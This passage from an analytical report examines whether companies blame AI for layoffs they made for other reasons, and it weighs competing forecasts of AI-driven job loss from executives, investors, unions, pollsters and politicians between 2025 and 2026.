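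Jack Dorsey was much more direct when he cut about 4,000 jobs at Block, the payments company he co-founded, in February 2026. He said that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building" could "do more and do it better". His claim was about what the tools could already do, which is easier to check than a forecast. But he didn't say in the statement which tasks the tools had taken over or how many jobs they had replaced. He also has an interest in the tools, because Block is building them. The claim will be more credible if Block keeps its services running for a couple of years without hiring people to do the old work.

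ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, announced 1,700 job cuts in January 2026 without citing AI. Its sales had risen 16 per cent the previous year, and it said it was making the changes "at a moment of strength". Roger Dassen, its finance chief, said the aim was to remove inefficient layers so that "engineers can be engineers again". Dylan called this rare honesty. It may be, but outsiders have no more proof of ASML's reason than of Block's, and removing bureaucracy is also a flattering explanation. ASML may have had less reason to cite AI, since investors already knew that the AI boom was bringing it orders.

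### Qantas moves work abroad

On 10 October 2026 the Australian airline Qantas said it would cut 850 jobs and move some corporate work offshore, presenting the changes as an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. Jose and Chen (2026) report in *Australian Companies Face 'AI Washing' Claims After Wave of Job Cuts, Offshoring* that the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of using AI to "launder" its job cuts. Unions say lower-paid workers abroad, rather than machines, are replacing Australians.

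Two months earlier, the Australian Financial Review had reported that Qantas might outsource up to 1,000 jobs to India. The airline confirmed to Information Age that it was talking to Accenture, but said it had made no decision and denied that job losses were planned. Its statement may have been literally true in August, but staff who relied on it would have been badly prepared for what happened in October.

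In February the two sides had taken the opposite positions. Qantas dismissed 30 people at its head office, and the same union said it had been told that AI would replace them. Croft (2026) reported in *Qantas denies replacing head office jobs with AI* that the airline denied this and said it was simplifying its management. Both sides could have been right both times, since these were different jobs. But offshoring angers people more than software does, which gives a company that is moving work to India a reason to blame software and a union a reason to blame offshoring.

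Qantas could largely settle the argument by saying how many of the 850 jobs will disappear and how many will move abroad. If someone in India takes over the same tasks, software has not replaced the Australian who did them. AI may still have contributed, for example by letting a smaller team abroad do the work.

### Do investors reward AI layoffs?

Several companies, including Block and the network-equipment maker Cisco, saw their shares rise sharply after announcing job cuts and a new strategy. But the Financial Times found that fewer than half of AI-related announcements over the previous year had lifted the share price the next day. Over the 30 trading days after an announcement, shares in companies that cited AI did almost 10 per cent worse than the technology-heavy Nasdaq index.

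The Nasdaq is a poor comparison, however. Many of the companies make software, and their shares had already fallen that year in an AI-driven sell-off. Those shares might have trailed the index whatever reason the companies gave for the layoffs. A better study would match them with similar companies that made similar cuts and did not mention AI. The analysis does show that an executive can't count on AI washing to raise the share price.

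Executives may still blame AI for layoffs if they believe it works, just as legislators claim credit that few voters notice. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune that companies once announced "phantom layoffs", which never took place, because news of job cuts raised their share prices. Investors eventually noticed, and the rises stopped. Any share price gains from blaming layoffs on AI could end in the same way.

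### What 59 per cent of managers admitted

A widely quoted survey seems to show that most companies admit to AI washing. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reported that 59 per cent of 1,000 American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints. NJBIA credited the survey to Resume.org, a site for people writing résumés. The managers answered anonymously through an online polling platform in December 2025.

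The 59 per cent combines 17 per cent who said their company did exactly this and 42 per cent who said it did so somewhat. The statement they were judging included a motive, so a manager who stressed AI for some other reason had no good way to answer. A company can also stress AI without lying, by emphasising one of three real causes. Hiring managers also seldom write what their companies tell shareholders.

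In the same survey, only 9 per cent said that AI had fully replaced some roles, while 45 per cent said it had partly reduced the need for new staff. The results suggest that many managers recognise AI washing when someone describes it to them, but they don't show what share of layoffs it affects. A résumé site also has an interest in a striking headline about job hunting.

### When AI really is the reason

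AI does cause some layoffs. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Financial Times that companies were already automating customer service, citing Salesforce as an example. Customer service departments employ many people on similar tasks, and boards see them as a cost. Claims Journal's *AI's Impact* (2026) reported in July that technology and finance were together losing 28,000 jobs a month and that AI was starting to affect American employment. That figure includes jobs lost for other reasons.

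AI may be having a larger effect on hiring than on layoffs. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, does not find the big layoff announcements very credible, but she thinks AI has helped companies manage with less hiring than usual. If she is right, some employers are blaming AI for layoffs it did not cause and not mentioning the jobs it helped them leave unfilled.

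Other employers cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. Cappelli advises people to read past the headline of an announcement, because the company often says further down that it only expects AI to cover the work. Insurers may be doing this. In July, *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?* (Snape, 2026) reported that their job cuts were intensifying while it was unclear whether the technology they were paying for would deliver the expected benefits.

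In November 2026 insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total in Challenger, Gray & Christmas's records, which include the 2008 financial crisis, according to Blumenfeld. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, and were tying it to long-term plans for how they would get work done (Inland News Today). Consumer-goods makers and insurers don't sell AI, so they have less reason to use their layoffs as advertising. But Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, and nobody can yet check whether machines will do the work.

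Companies also cut jobs to pay for AI. The software company Atlassian said in March that cutting 1,600 roles would help fund its investment in AI, and Autodesk gave a similar explanation for cutting 1,000 jobs in January. AI is a real reason for these layoffs, although it has not necessarily taken over the work. A researcher named Zhao, quoted in CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear*, said that many current layoffs move money between parts of a business and have little to do with whether software could replace the workers.

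An outsider can often tell these cases apart by asking which tasks workers stopped doing, which system does them now and whether anyone is later hired to do them.

| What happened | What the employer should be able to show | What to look for a year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI took over the work | The tasks, the system and the date it went into use | The work still gets done, and nobody new is doing it by hand |
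| The employer expects AI to take over | Trial results, a timetable and a plan for covering the work meanwhile | The system arrives, or the employer starts rehiring |
| The cuts pay for AI | The budget that shrank and the one that grew | The old activity stays smaller while AI spending rises |
| AI washing | Little beyond general talk of AI, often alongside weak sales or past over-hiring | The work has moved to cheaper staff, or there is less of it to do |

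Rehiring is the most useful of these signs, but it takes time to appear. ITPro reports that a third of British technology leaders say they cut staff because of AI and now regret it. It also cites research suggesting that employers are refilling jobs lost to AI, often offshore. Regret alone does not show that these employers were AI washing, because they may have sincerely expected the software to work. Forrester applies the term to both premature and dishonest cuts, but misjudging what software can do is different from never planning to use it.

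A fall in demand can also make it hard to tell whether AI has replaced workers. If the insurer loses customers in the year it installs a chatbot, it will not rehire, whether or not the chatbot works. An observer would have to compare claims per handler before and after the installation, and companies rarely publish that figure.

### Why some employers leave AI out

Employers also have reasons to hide AI's part in layoffs. People have little incentive to improve software they think will replace them. In his June 2025 message, Jassy encouraged staff to attend AI training and experiment with the tools, but told them the tools would probably shrink the workforce. One former Oracle strategist told the Financial Times that the company had pressed staff to use AI and was using them to train their own replacement.

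CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) described a survey of 1,000 Americans laid off in the previous two years. Resume Genius, which sells help with job applications, ran the survey. Of the respondents, 22 per cent said their employer had confirmed that AI or automation played a part, and another 31 per cent suspected it. A worker's suspicion is weak evidence, since few people see the discussions that led to their dismissal. Even the 22 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 0.7 per cent of layoffs in 2026 for which employers publicly cited AI. Some employers may tell workers things they leave out of announcements, but the gap is so large that the sample probably also heavily over-represented office workers.

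### The risk of misleading investors

American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. To prove fraud, investors or the regulator must usually also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A false reason for a decision can count as misleading. In a 1991 merger case, the Supreme Court accepted that directors could mislead shareholders by misstating why they had recommended the merger. Shargel warned that companies could face serious repercussions if financial regulators thought that AI washing had misled shareholders or the public.

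The Securities and Exchange Commission has punished false claims about AI, though not in connection with layoffs. In 2024 two investment advisers agreed to pay a combined $400,000 after the commission accused them of claiming to use AI in ways that they did not. A case about layoffs would be harder to win, because most layoffs have several causes and a company that uses any AI can argue that AI played some part. Schloetzer thinks executives like to blame AI partly because the claim is so hard to disprove.

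The law also affects how companies word these explanations. "Our software now handles 40 per cent of claims" is a statement of fact that internal records could contradict, whereas "We expect AI to handle more of this work" is a forecast, which the safe harbour largely protects. So lawyers may be partly responsible for the vague wording that Cappelli complains about. A company usually runs even less risk if it doesn't mention AI, unless the omission makes something else it has said misleading.

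Schloetzer proposes that a chief executive instead say that, of 500 jobs cut, about 150 went because the company automated particular back-office tasks and 350 because of market conditions and a change of strategy. Investors could check this against the company's later hiring. The company would still have to decide how to count a job that software had taken over but that falling sales would soon have eliminated anyway.

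## Who gains from forecasting mass job loss, and who gains from denying it?

When an employer explains a layoff that has already happened, people can check the explanation against the company's later hiring. AI companies, their investors and campaign groups mostly make claims about future job losses. The two best-known forecasters run rival AI companies, and both have changed what they say.

### What Dario Amodei forecast

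Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as saying in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. It quoted him directly describing a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

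The word "could" gives no probability. The unemployment figure is easier to check than the claim about entry-level white-collar jobs, which no agency counts. The American labour force is about 170 million, so a rise in unemployment from 4 to 10 per cent would put about 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20 per cent about 27 million more. Employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026.

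In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated that AI could "displace" half of these jobs in one to five years. Later in the essay he wrote that they would be "disrupted", a weaker word, since a job can change a great deal without disappearing. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He argued that displaced farm workers once moved into factories because machines could do only some of what people can do. He expects AI to be good at whatever new jobs appear, so he would "bet pretty strongly against" the same recovery.

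By May Amodei sounded calmer. Sitting beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, people do the remaining 10 per cent and become ten times as productive. His argument relies on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of something when it becomes cheaper to use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that either Amodei had changed his mind on the evidence or pessimism had become a political liability for Anthropic.

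But the January essay uses the same arithmetic to describe a middle stage of mechanisation, which ends when machines do almost everything and employment in the trade collapses. In May Amodei described the middle stage but not the collapse, though he warned that AI's speed might cause "big disruption". His emphasis had changed more than his argument. In June he again raised the possibility of lasting job loss, and Anthropic wrote in a policy framework (2026) that some displacement might be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much".

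In September, Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. The figures below come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* and Axios's *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of tasks using AI | Extra output by 2030 | Unemployment | White-collar employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | little affected | little affected |
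| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 4.6% | down about 4% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32.4% | nearly 12% | down more than 20% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and only near the bottom. That scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves and businesses that adopt them quickly. Some outside economists who reviewed the model thought it was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible. The model leaves out recessions, so it can't show what would happen if people who lost their jobs spent less and caused further layoffs.

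### What Sam Altman admitted

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in 2025 that "a lot of jobs will go away" (Moneywise's *Sam Altman says he was initially wrong about AI*). In May 2026 he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects (Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026)).

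His admission was narrower than the headlines about it. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had. He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), but he also said "it still may" happen.

Altman gave no job figures, but said he had let an AI answer his messages, then gone back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with a person. This is weak evidence about people waiting for an insurance payment, though it may be true of those who write to a famous chief executive. The organization hosting him had announced that AI was replacing some of its jobs.

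### The investors' case for calm

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has invested billions in AI companies. Three weeks before Altman spoke, George (2026), a partner at the firm, accused the pessimists in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argued that when machines make something cheaper, people want more of it or spend the savings on something else, and that either creates work.

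His account of the present is mostly sound. Studies of total employment have found little effect from AI, and he acknowledged that entry-level jobs in exposed occupations had become harder to find. He called these losses small overall and said they seemed to be easing. He also found that companies on investor calls mentioned AI helping workers eight times as often as AI replacing them. That is poor evidence, because employers can freely choose which part of AI's role to talk about.

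The historical examples show that work reappears, but not who gets it. George says that spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs while the number of financial analysts grew by about 1.5 million, but the new analysts may not have been the old bookkeepers. These changes were also slower than the ones pessimists fear. Farming fell from about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century to 2 per cent in 2017, or roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. In Anthropic's model, knowledge workers are about 62 per cent of the workforce. If their employment fell by a fifth in four years, the loss would be about 3 percentage points of the workforce a year, roughly ten times as fast as the decline in farming.

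George and Amodei also disagree less directly than their language suggests. George calls "economy-wide, permanent unemployment" a fantasy. Unemployment could reach 12 per cent in 2030 and fall back by 2040, which would fit both Amodei's forecast and George's denial. Amodei also says outright that there is no fixed lump of labour, so he does not commit that fallacy. They disagree about whether AI will be able to do the new jobs too, and George's examples can't answer that because no earlier machine could do most kinds of office work.

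### Two readings of every motive

Amodei's forecast works as an advertisement. He gave it to Axios after a day on stage promoting new models, and a warning that software will do junior analysts' work gives banks a reason to buy that software. But the forecast also invites regulation and makes the industry unpopular. Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 per cent on AI companies' revenue from each use of their models, and pointed out that the tax would go against his own economic interest. A sceptic can reply that his rivals would pay it too.

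Firms can also gain from playing down job loss. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when Altman spoke, and a company in that position benefits from reassuring governments and customers. Yet some prospective investors presumably hope to profit from firms replacing paid staff with software, and Altman was telling them that this had gone more slowly than he expected. Andreessen Horowitz has a clearer interest in calming fears of job loss, since they could bring regulation and slow sales at the companies it invests in. Lichtenberg (2026) makes that point in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* but adds that the conflict of interest doesn't make the firm's argument wrong.

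Unions can also gain from either forecasting mass job loss or denying it. A union that forecasts mass automation gives people a reason to join and has a case for limits on the software. When it fights a particular layoff, it may do better to deny that AI was involved, because management can reverse a layoff that was its own choice. The Australian Services Union took each position in turn against Qantas in 2026.

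Even the direction of AI companies' bias is unclear, so a listener can't tell how to correct for it. The most useful statements may come from people who contradict their own employer. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market, and that unemployment had not risen faster among the workers most exposed to AI than among others (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). This was awkward for his chief executive, Dario Amodei, though it agreed with what Amodei had conceded in January about the present.

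### Which forecasts can fail

A date and a measurable result do more to make a forecast trustworthy than anything about the speaker's motives.

| Claim | When to check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | May 2030 | Unemployment has stayed far below 10% |
| McCrory, July 2026: AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher in a year | July 2027 | Unemployment has risen, mainly in exposed occupations |
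| George, May 2026: at the current rate, software job postings will pass their pre-pandemic level in under two years | May 2028 | Postings are still below that level |
| Altman, May 2026: there will be no "jobs apocalypse" | No date given | He set no threshold |
| George, May 2026: AI will not cause permanent mass unemployment | Never | Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent |

The short end of Amodei's range has passed. Unemployment was a little above 4 per cent a year after his interview and 4 per cent in November 2026. The long end is still open, so McCrory could be right about 2027 without Amodei being wrong about 2030. If the job losses have not come by 2030, Amodei could still say that he had only claimed they "could" happen. If he had put the chance at, say, 30 per cent, readers could judge his accuracy over several forecasts.

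The forecast's deadline also has to stay fixed. In late November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) described the warning as covering the next five years, which would move the deadline from 2030 to 2031. This may only be loose reporting, but if the five years restart each time someone repeats the forecast, it can never be proved wrong.

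Testing McCrory's claim requires a way to distinguish the effects of AI from those of an ordinary recession. Researchers at Anthropic had suggested one in March. Fortune (2026) reported that their method would clearly detect a doubling of unemployment, from 3 to 6 per cent, in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. No such doubling had happened by then. A recession that began in construction should affect those occupations less than others, whereas a wave of office automation should affect them first.

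### Critics who borrow the industry's boasts

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's claims about the power of its products and treats that power as a threat. If a company says its software can do anyone's job and an alarmed critic agrees, both leave the public believing that the software works as advertised.

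Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, makes the same charge against Senator Bernie Sanders, without using Vinsel's word. Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. In a 2025 report, Sanders warned that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years, about 60 per cent of today's payrolls. The figure came mainly from his staff asking ChatGPT, a product of the industry he was attacking, to assess federal job descriptions.

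That is a good objection to the number, but it doesn't refute the worry. A critic who repeats a company's claim is wrong only if the claim is wrong, and Scherer's argument that it is wrong is out of date. He describes unreliability as a permanent feature of these systems and cites a 2025 experiment in which AI made programmers 19 per cent slower, but programmers now use far more capable systems. His point that AI has not produced a visible jump in national productivity is stronger. The danger he emphasises, a crash in AI investment, also suits an organisation that wants to limit the power of large technology companies.

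The charge of criti-hype is most useful as a reason to check where a critic's evidence came from. Payroll records showing fewer young programmers don't depend on anyone's sales pitch, whereas a chatbot's estimate of which jobs chatbots can do largely depends on one.

### How an exposure estimate becomes a headline

The most famous estimate of this kind came nine years before ChatGPT. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They based the figure on automation scores for 702 occupations, which they extended from judgements about 70. Nicole Wu later used the same scores in her study of whom workers blame.

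Frey and Osborne added up everyone employed in an occupation that scored above 0.7, so an occupation with a million workers would add all of them to the total at 0.71 and none at 0.69. Claims adjusters scored 0.98, which meant that their occupation looked very much like the ones the researchers had judged automatable, not that 98 per cent of them would lose their jobs.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the automation they thought possible was "perhaps a decade or two" away, and that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would be lost. News reports often left this out and announced that robots would take nearly half of all jobs. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers did and estimated that 9 per cent of American jobs were automatable. Their figure was lower because people with the same job title do different work, much of it hard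 to automate. American payrolls have since grown from about 136 million in 2013 to roughly 160 million. That growth refutes the headlines, at least so far, but not the paper, which never forecast a fall in total employment.

News coverage of AI scenarios can lead with the most extreme one. After Anthropic published three possible futures, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) took its headline from the extreme one. In June, Gizmodo had reported Anthropic's policy framework under a headline about 25 per cent unemployment, although the framework also planned for 5 and 10 per cent. Anthropic chose to publish the figures in both cases, and journalists chose which to put first.

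For its report *AI & Jobs*, TechEquity, an advocacy group concerned with technology's effects on workers, reviewed 28 of the studies that news articles and opinion pieces cite most. By its count, 13 found that AI was causing or would cause significant displacement, 13 found the effect unclear, and 2 expected new jobs to make up for the losses. More than half of the first 13 had used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. TechEquity says that the more rigorous studies were less certain and got fewer headlines.

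The review explains exposure scores well, but its count can't show what research as a whole has found, because its sample is the research the press cited. Putting "is causing" and "will cause" in one category also mixes measurements with forecasts. TechEquity also has a case to make, telling workers that in many cases they are losing to "a story being told about a machine" and that the future is up to them. A group that wants workers to organise needs them to believe that management could decide differently. Employers often could, but an AI tool that actually does the work still changes what workers can win.

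### Polls that test a message

In a 2026 slide deck, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, reported that 79 per cent of Americans were concerned that the government had no plan for workers who lose jobs to AI. Only 26 per cent trusted leaders who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 67 per cent did not. AI ranked 29th in importance among the 39 issues the firm tested, but it had risen the most in a year.

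The last slide reports experiments on more than a thousand political videos, which found that economic populism about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its example script begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs," and gives no source. By comparison, Anthropic's extreme scenario has unemployment of about 12 per cent in 2030, and Amodei's most alarming figure was 20 per cent. The script's opening line inflates the threat and states it with false certainty, and the advertisement goes on to promise everyone a guaranteed job. The slide shows results for groups of videos, so the effect of the 75 per cent claim itself is unclear.

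The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters have included large technology companies, attacked the deck as Democratic messaging presented as research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* is right that the 75 per cent figure has no credible basis, and it is also right about some of the questions. One asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and letting technology companies "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". The 58 per cent who chose helping workers could not say that they wanted both help and growth.

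Other parts of the attack are weaker. ITIF says that the poll primed people by presenting the economy as rigged, but that language comes from the introduction to the slides. The finding that 64 per cent think America is rigged for the elite comes from a separate survey, which offered "mostly fair" as the alternative and which Blue Rose ran three months before the one on jobs and AI. ITIF also complains that the deck buries its most balanced result, that 44 per cent were optimistic about AI's development and 41 per cent pessimistic. But ITIF is selective too, as it doesn't mention the deck's question about AI's long-term effect on society, on which 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic.

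When asked whether they worried that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, 52 per cent of respondents said yes. When the question added "because of artificial intelligence", 56 per cent said yes. Losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job, so the second number should be smaller. Mentioning AI seems to have made some people more worried, even though the question covered a narrower risk.

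## How do governments and parties describe AI's effect on jobs?

In December 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Barack Obama's White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which said that 9 to 47 per cent of American jobs were under threat over the next decade or two. The low estimate came from Arntz and her colleagues and the high one from Frey and Osborne, and giving both was fairer than most news coverage. The report also predicted that automation would affect low-paid work most, including 83 per cent of jobs that paid under $20 an hour and only 4 per cent of those that paid over $40. That prediction has proved less accurate, because the AI systems that arrived six years later were best at office work.

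Three months after that report, Steven Mnuchin, the new Treasury secretary, told Axios that the threat of AI taking American jobs was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar screen. He gave no source. Nobody in 2017 knew enough to rule out losses for half a century, and his own government had just published a much shorter range, though unemployment kept falling for the next three years. He later said that he had been thinking of something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, and that robotics was already here.

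Andrew Yang, a businessman who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, built his campaign on the opposite claim. He said that new technology put one in three American workers at risk of losing their jobs within twelve years, and he proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month. He also blamed automation for the loss of four million manufacturing jobs, though Chinese imports had partly caused those losses. This mistake mattered less than it would have in a speech for tariffs, because his payment would have gone to laid-off workers whatever the cause of their layoffs.

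### What the Trump administration has claimed

David Sacks, a technology investor who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI, set the administration's tone in 2025. "You're not going to lose your job to AI," he told a conference in Washington, according to Quartz. He said people would instead lose their jobs to someone who used AI better. He expected no great wave of unemployment and thought AI could raise economic growth to 4 or 5 per cent, but he did not say when this would happen or how he had reached the number.

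Saying that workers will lose their jobs to a colleague who uses AI still admits that they will lose them, though it sounds like a denial. If one claims handler with good software does the work of two, the second is out of work, and Sacks words this as her own fault for not keeping up. He also compared resisting AI to telling the tides to stop, but governments and employers have a good deal of control over how fast firms adopt it.

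In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) contrasted this with Challenger's figures for July, when announced job cuts were 140 per cent higher than a year earlier and employers linked nearly half of them to AI or "technological updates". This was thin evidence against Sacks, because "technological updates" covers a lot that has nothing to do with AI. The Stanford payroll study of young workers came out only later in August. Given what he could have known, Sacks could reasonably say that no mass job loss had happened, but not that Amodei's forecast had been refuted, since it covered one to five years and was less than three months old. His supporting argument,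 that AI models needed constant prompting and checking by people, has become outdated faster than his conclusion.

Trump went much further. In September 2026 a presenter on GB News, a British channel, asked him about workers facing disruption. He said AI would create millions of jobs, then added that "so far I'm right because it's creating millions and millions of jobs", and said these were construction jobs. Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions' of Jobs* (2026) reported the interview. His answer moved from a forecast to a claim about the present, which can already be checked.

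The United States has a little over eight million construction workers. If Trump's "millions and millions" means even two million, AI projects would be employing about a quarter of them. His own earlier figures also undercut the claim. In January 2025 he announced Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and its partners, which was supposed to spend $500 billion and create more than 100,000 jobs. At that rate, two million jobs would take $10 trillion. The most generous serious estimate of extra jobs in the industries that build and equip data centres is 320,000, including factory workers as well as builders.

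### Who counted the million jobs

That estimate comes from The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in the same week as Trump's interview. The magazine drew on several counts to estimate that AI had created around one million American jobs so far, and compared that with the roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI since mid-2023.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
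|---|---|---|
| The Economist | Jobs in five industries central to building data centres, above the trend in construction and manufacturing since 2023 | 320,000 |
| The Economist | Jobs in professional occupations close to AI, above the trend in all professional jobs since 2022 | 730,000 |
| LinkedIn | New AI-specific jobs, 2023–25 | about 640,000 |
| LinkedIn | New data-centre jobs, 2023–25 | nearly 500,000 |
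| Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group | Professional jobs that would not exist without AI | about 1 million |

The magazine's own two counts add up to 1.05 million. To get a million jobs created by AI, though, AI has to have caused practically all the extra growth in both groups, and the article says that it did not. Grid upgrades and other factory building explain some of the first group, and AI "will not have created every single one" of the second. The two LinkedIn counts also come to more than a million, but they rely on what people write in their profiles. A software developer whose employer renames her an AI engineer has a new title and the same job. (World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) gives larger LinkedIn figures, 1.3 million AI roles and 600,000 data-centre jobs, in a passage about the global workforce. They probably aren't American totals.)

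The comparison with 200,000 layoffs is the weakest part. The Economist counted every job above trend as a gain, whatever the employer said about it, but counted as losses only the cuts that employers had publicly blamed on AI. The same article reports that since the start of 2023, customer service has lost about a tenth of its jobs, and secretarial and administrative work roughly 15 per cent. There were about 3 million customer-service workers and 2 million secretaries and assistants in 2023, so those two occupations alone lost roughly 590,000 jobs. AI didn't cause all of those losses either, and secretarial jobs had been declining for decades. But if the same generous method is applied to both gains and losses, most of the gap between them disappears.

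Still, the article has evidence for its general view. Between 2023 and 2025, employment of paralegals, whom many people expected AI to replace, grew by about 11 per cent and employment of market-research analysts grew by 6 per cent, while overall employment grew by about 2.5 per cent. AI may well have created more American jobs than it has destroyed so far. The one million figure is a rough upper estimate of only one side of that comparison.

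Later articles repeated The Economist's estimate without its caveats. Three days later, Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Destroy Jobs* (2026) announced "over a million new positions", although the text underneath said "roughly one million". The next day, in *One Million Jobs, Zero Apocalypse* on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote that advances in AI had created about a million jobs and had once again proved to be a net producer of work. Bolt cited The Economist and repeated both of its sub-totals, but the summary at the top of the page says only that AI has created a million jobs. *AI and the Labor Market*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, goes further in its subtitle, which says that American workers are "winning the AI era".

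### How Sanders's staff reached 97 million

In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate's health and labour committee, who work for Bernie Sanders, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. According to its subtitle, AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The staff explained their method, which most people who publish alarming figures don't do.

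The staff found detailed tasks for 774 of the 867 occupations on the government's list, 15,638 tasks in all. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to put each task in one of four classes: impossible to automate within ten years, possible with a person still involved, partly possible, or fully possible. They averaged the results into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They then multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. The total across occupations was 97 million displaced workers.

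The staff's method goes wrong when it converts a job's exposure to AI into job losses. Suppose a claims handler has three core tasks, which count double, and two supplementary ones, and that a full rating scores 1 and a partial one 0.5 (an invented scale). If the model rates two core tasks as fully doable by software, the third as partly doable and the supplementary tasks as not doable, the job scores 5 out of 8, or 62.5 per cent. An economist would call that score the job's exposure. The staff's method assumes that an insurer with 1,000 handlers would dismiss 625 of them. It leaves out the cost of the software, any growth in the number of claims, and the possibility that handlers spend the freed hours on work software can't do.

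Some of the individual results should have made the staff doubt the model. It expected automation to replace 40 per cent of registered nurses, 61 per cent of janitors and 65 per cent of teaching assistants. Its figure for software developers was 54 per cent, lower than for janitors, even though software development is the occupation with the best evidence of harm so far. The Economist reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,000 by 2035. The staff estimated that just four occupations in that group (customer-service representatives, general clerks, secretaries and bookkeepers) would lose 7 million jobs in a similar period. The Bureau's forecasts lean heavily on past trends and may miss a sudden change, but an estimate nine times as large needs better evidence than a chatbot's answers.

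The staff did warn in the text that "no one knows exactly what will happen," and they called the estimate one potential future with all the limitations of ChatGPT. Judged by what the staff could have known, that is honest. But the headline number and a table that gives job losses to the last digit (3,310,372 fast-food workers) weaken the warnings.

Elsewhere the staff chose evidence less carefully. A table lists companies' statements about AI beside their layoffs, leading readers to connect the two. Amazon's entry lists 27,000 job cuts since 2022, but Amazon made most of them before it had much generative AI that could replace workers. UPS's entry lists 20,000 planned cuts, which the company had attributed mainly to its decision to carry fewer parcels for Amazon. The staff also presented Axios's paraphrase of Amodei's forecast as a direct quotation.

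Some of the proposed remedies fit the problem better than others. A tax on robots to support displaced workers would reach them, and a 32-hour week might too. A ban on share buybacks would not specifically help a bookkeeper replaced by AI. Sanders had wanted several of these measures for years, and the forecast gave him a new reason to propose them.

That December, Sanders cited the report's figure of 100 million in the Guardian without its warnings, as part of a case for Congress to act. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was proposing a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund financed by a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies' stock. He justifies the proposal by arguing that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, an argument that doesn't depend on the 97 million figure. Garekar also writes that AI had already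 eliminated more than 115,000 jobs in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Challenger's count of announced cuts, which had reached only 121,401 by the end of October.

### Hawley's unnamed experts

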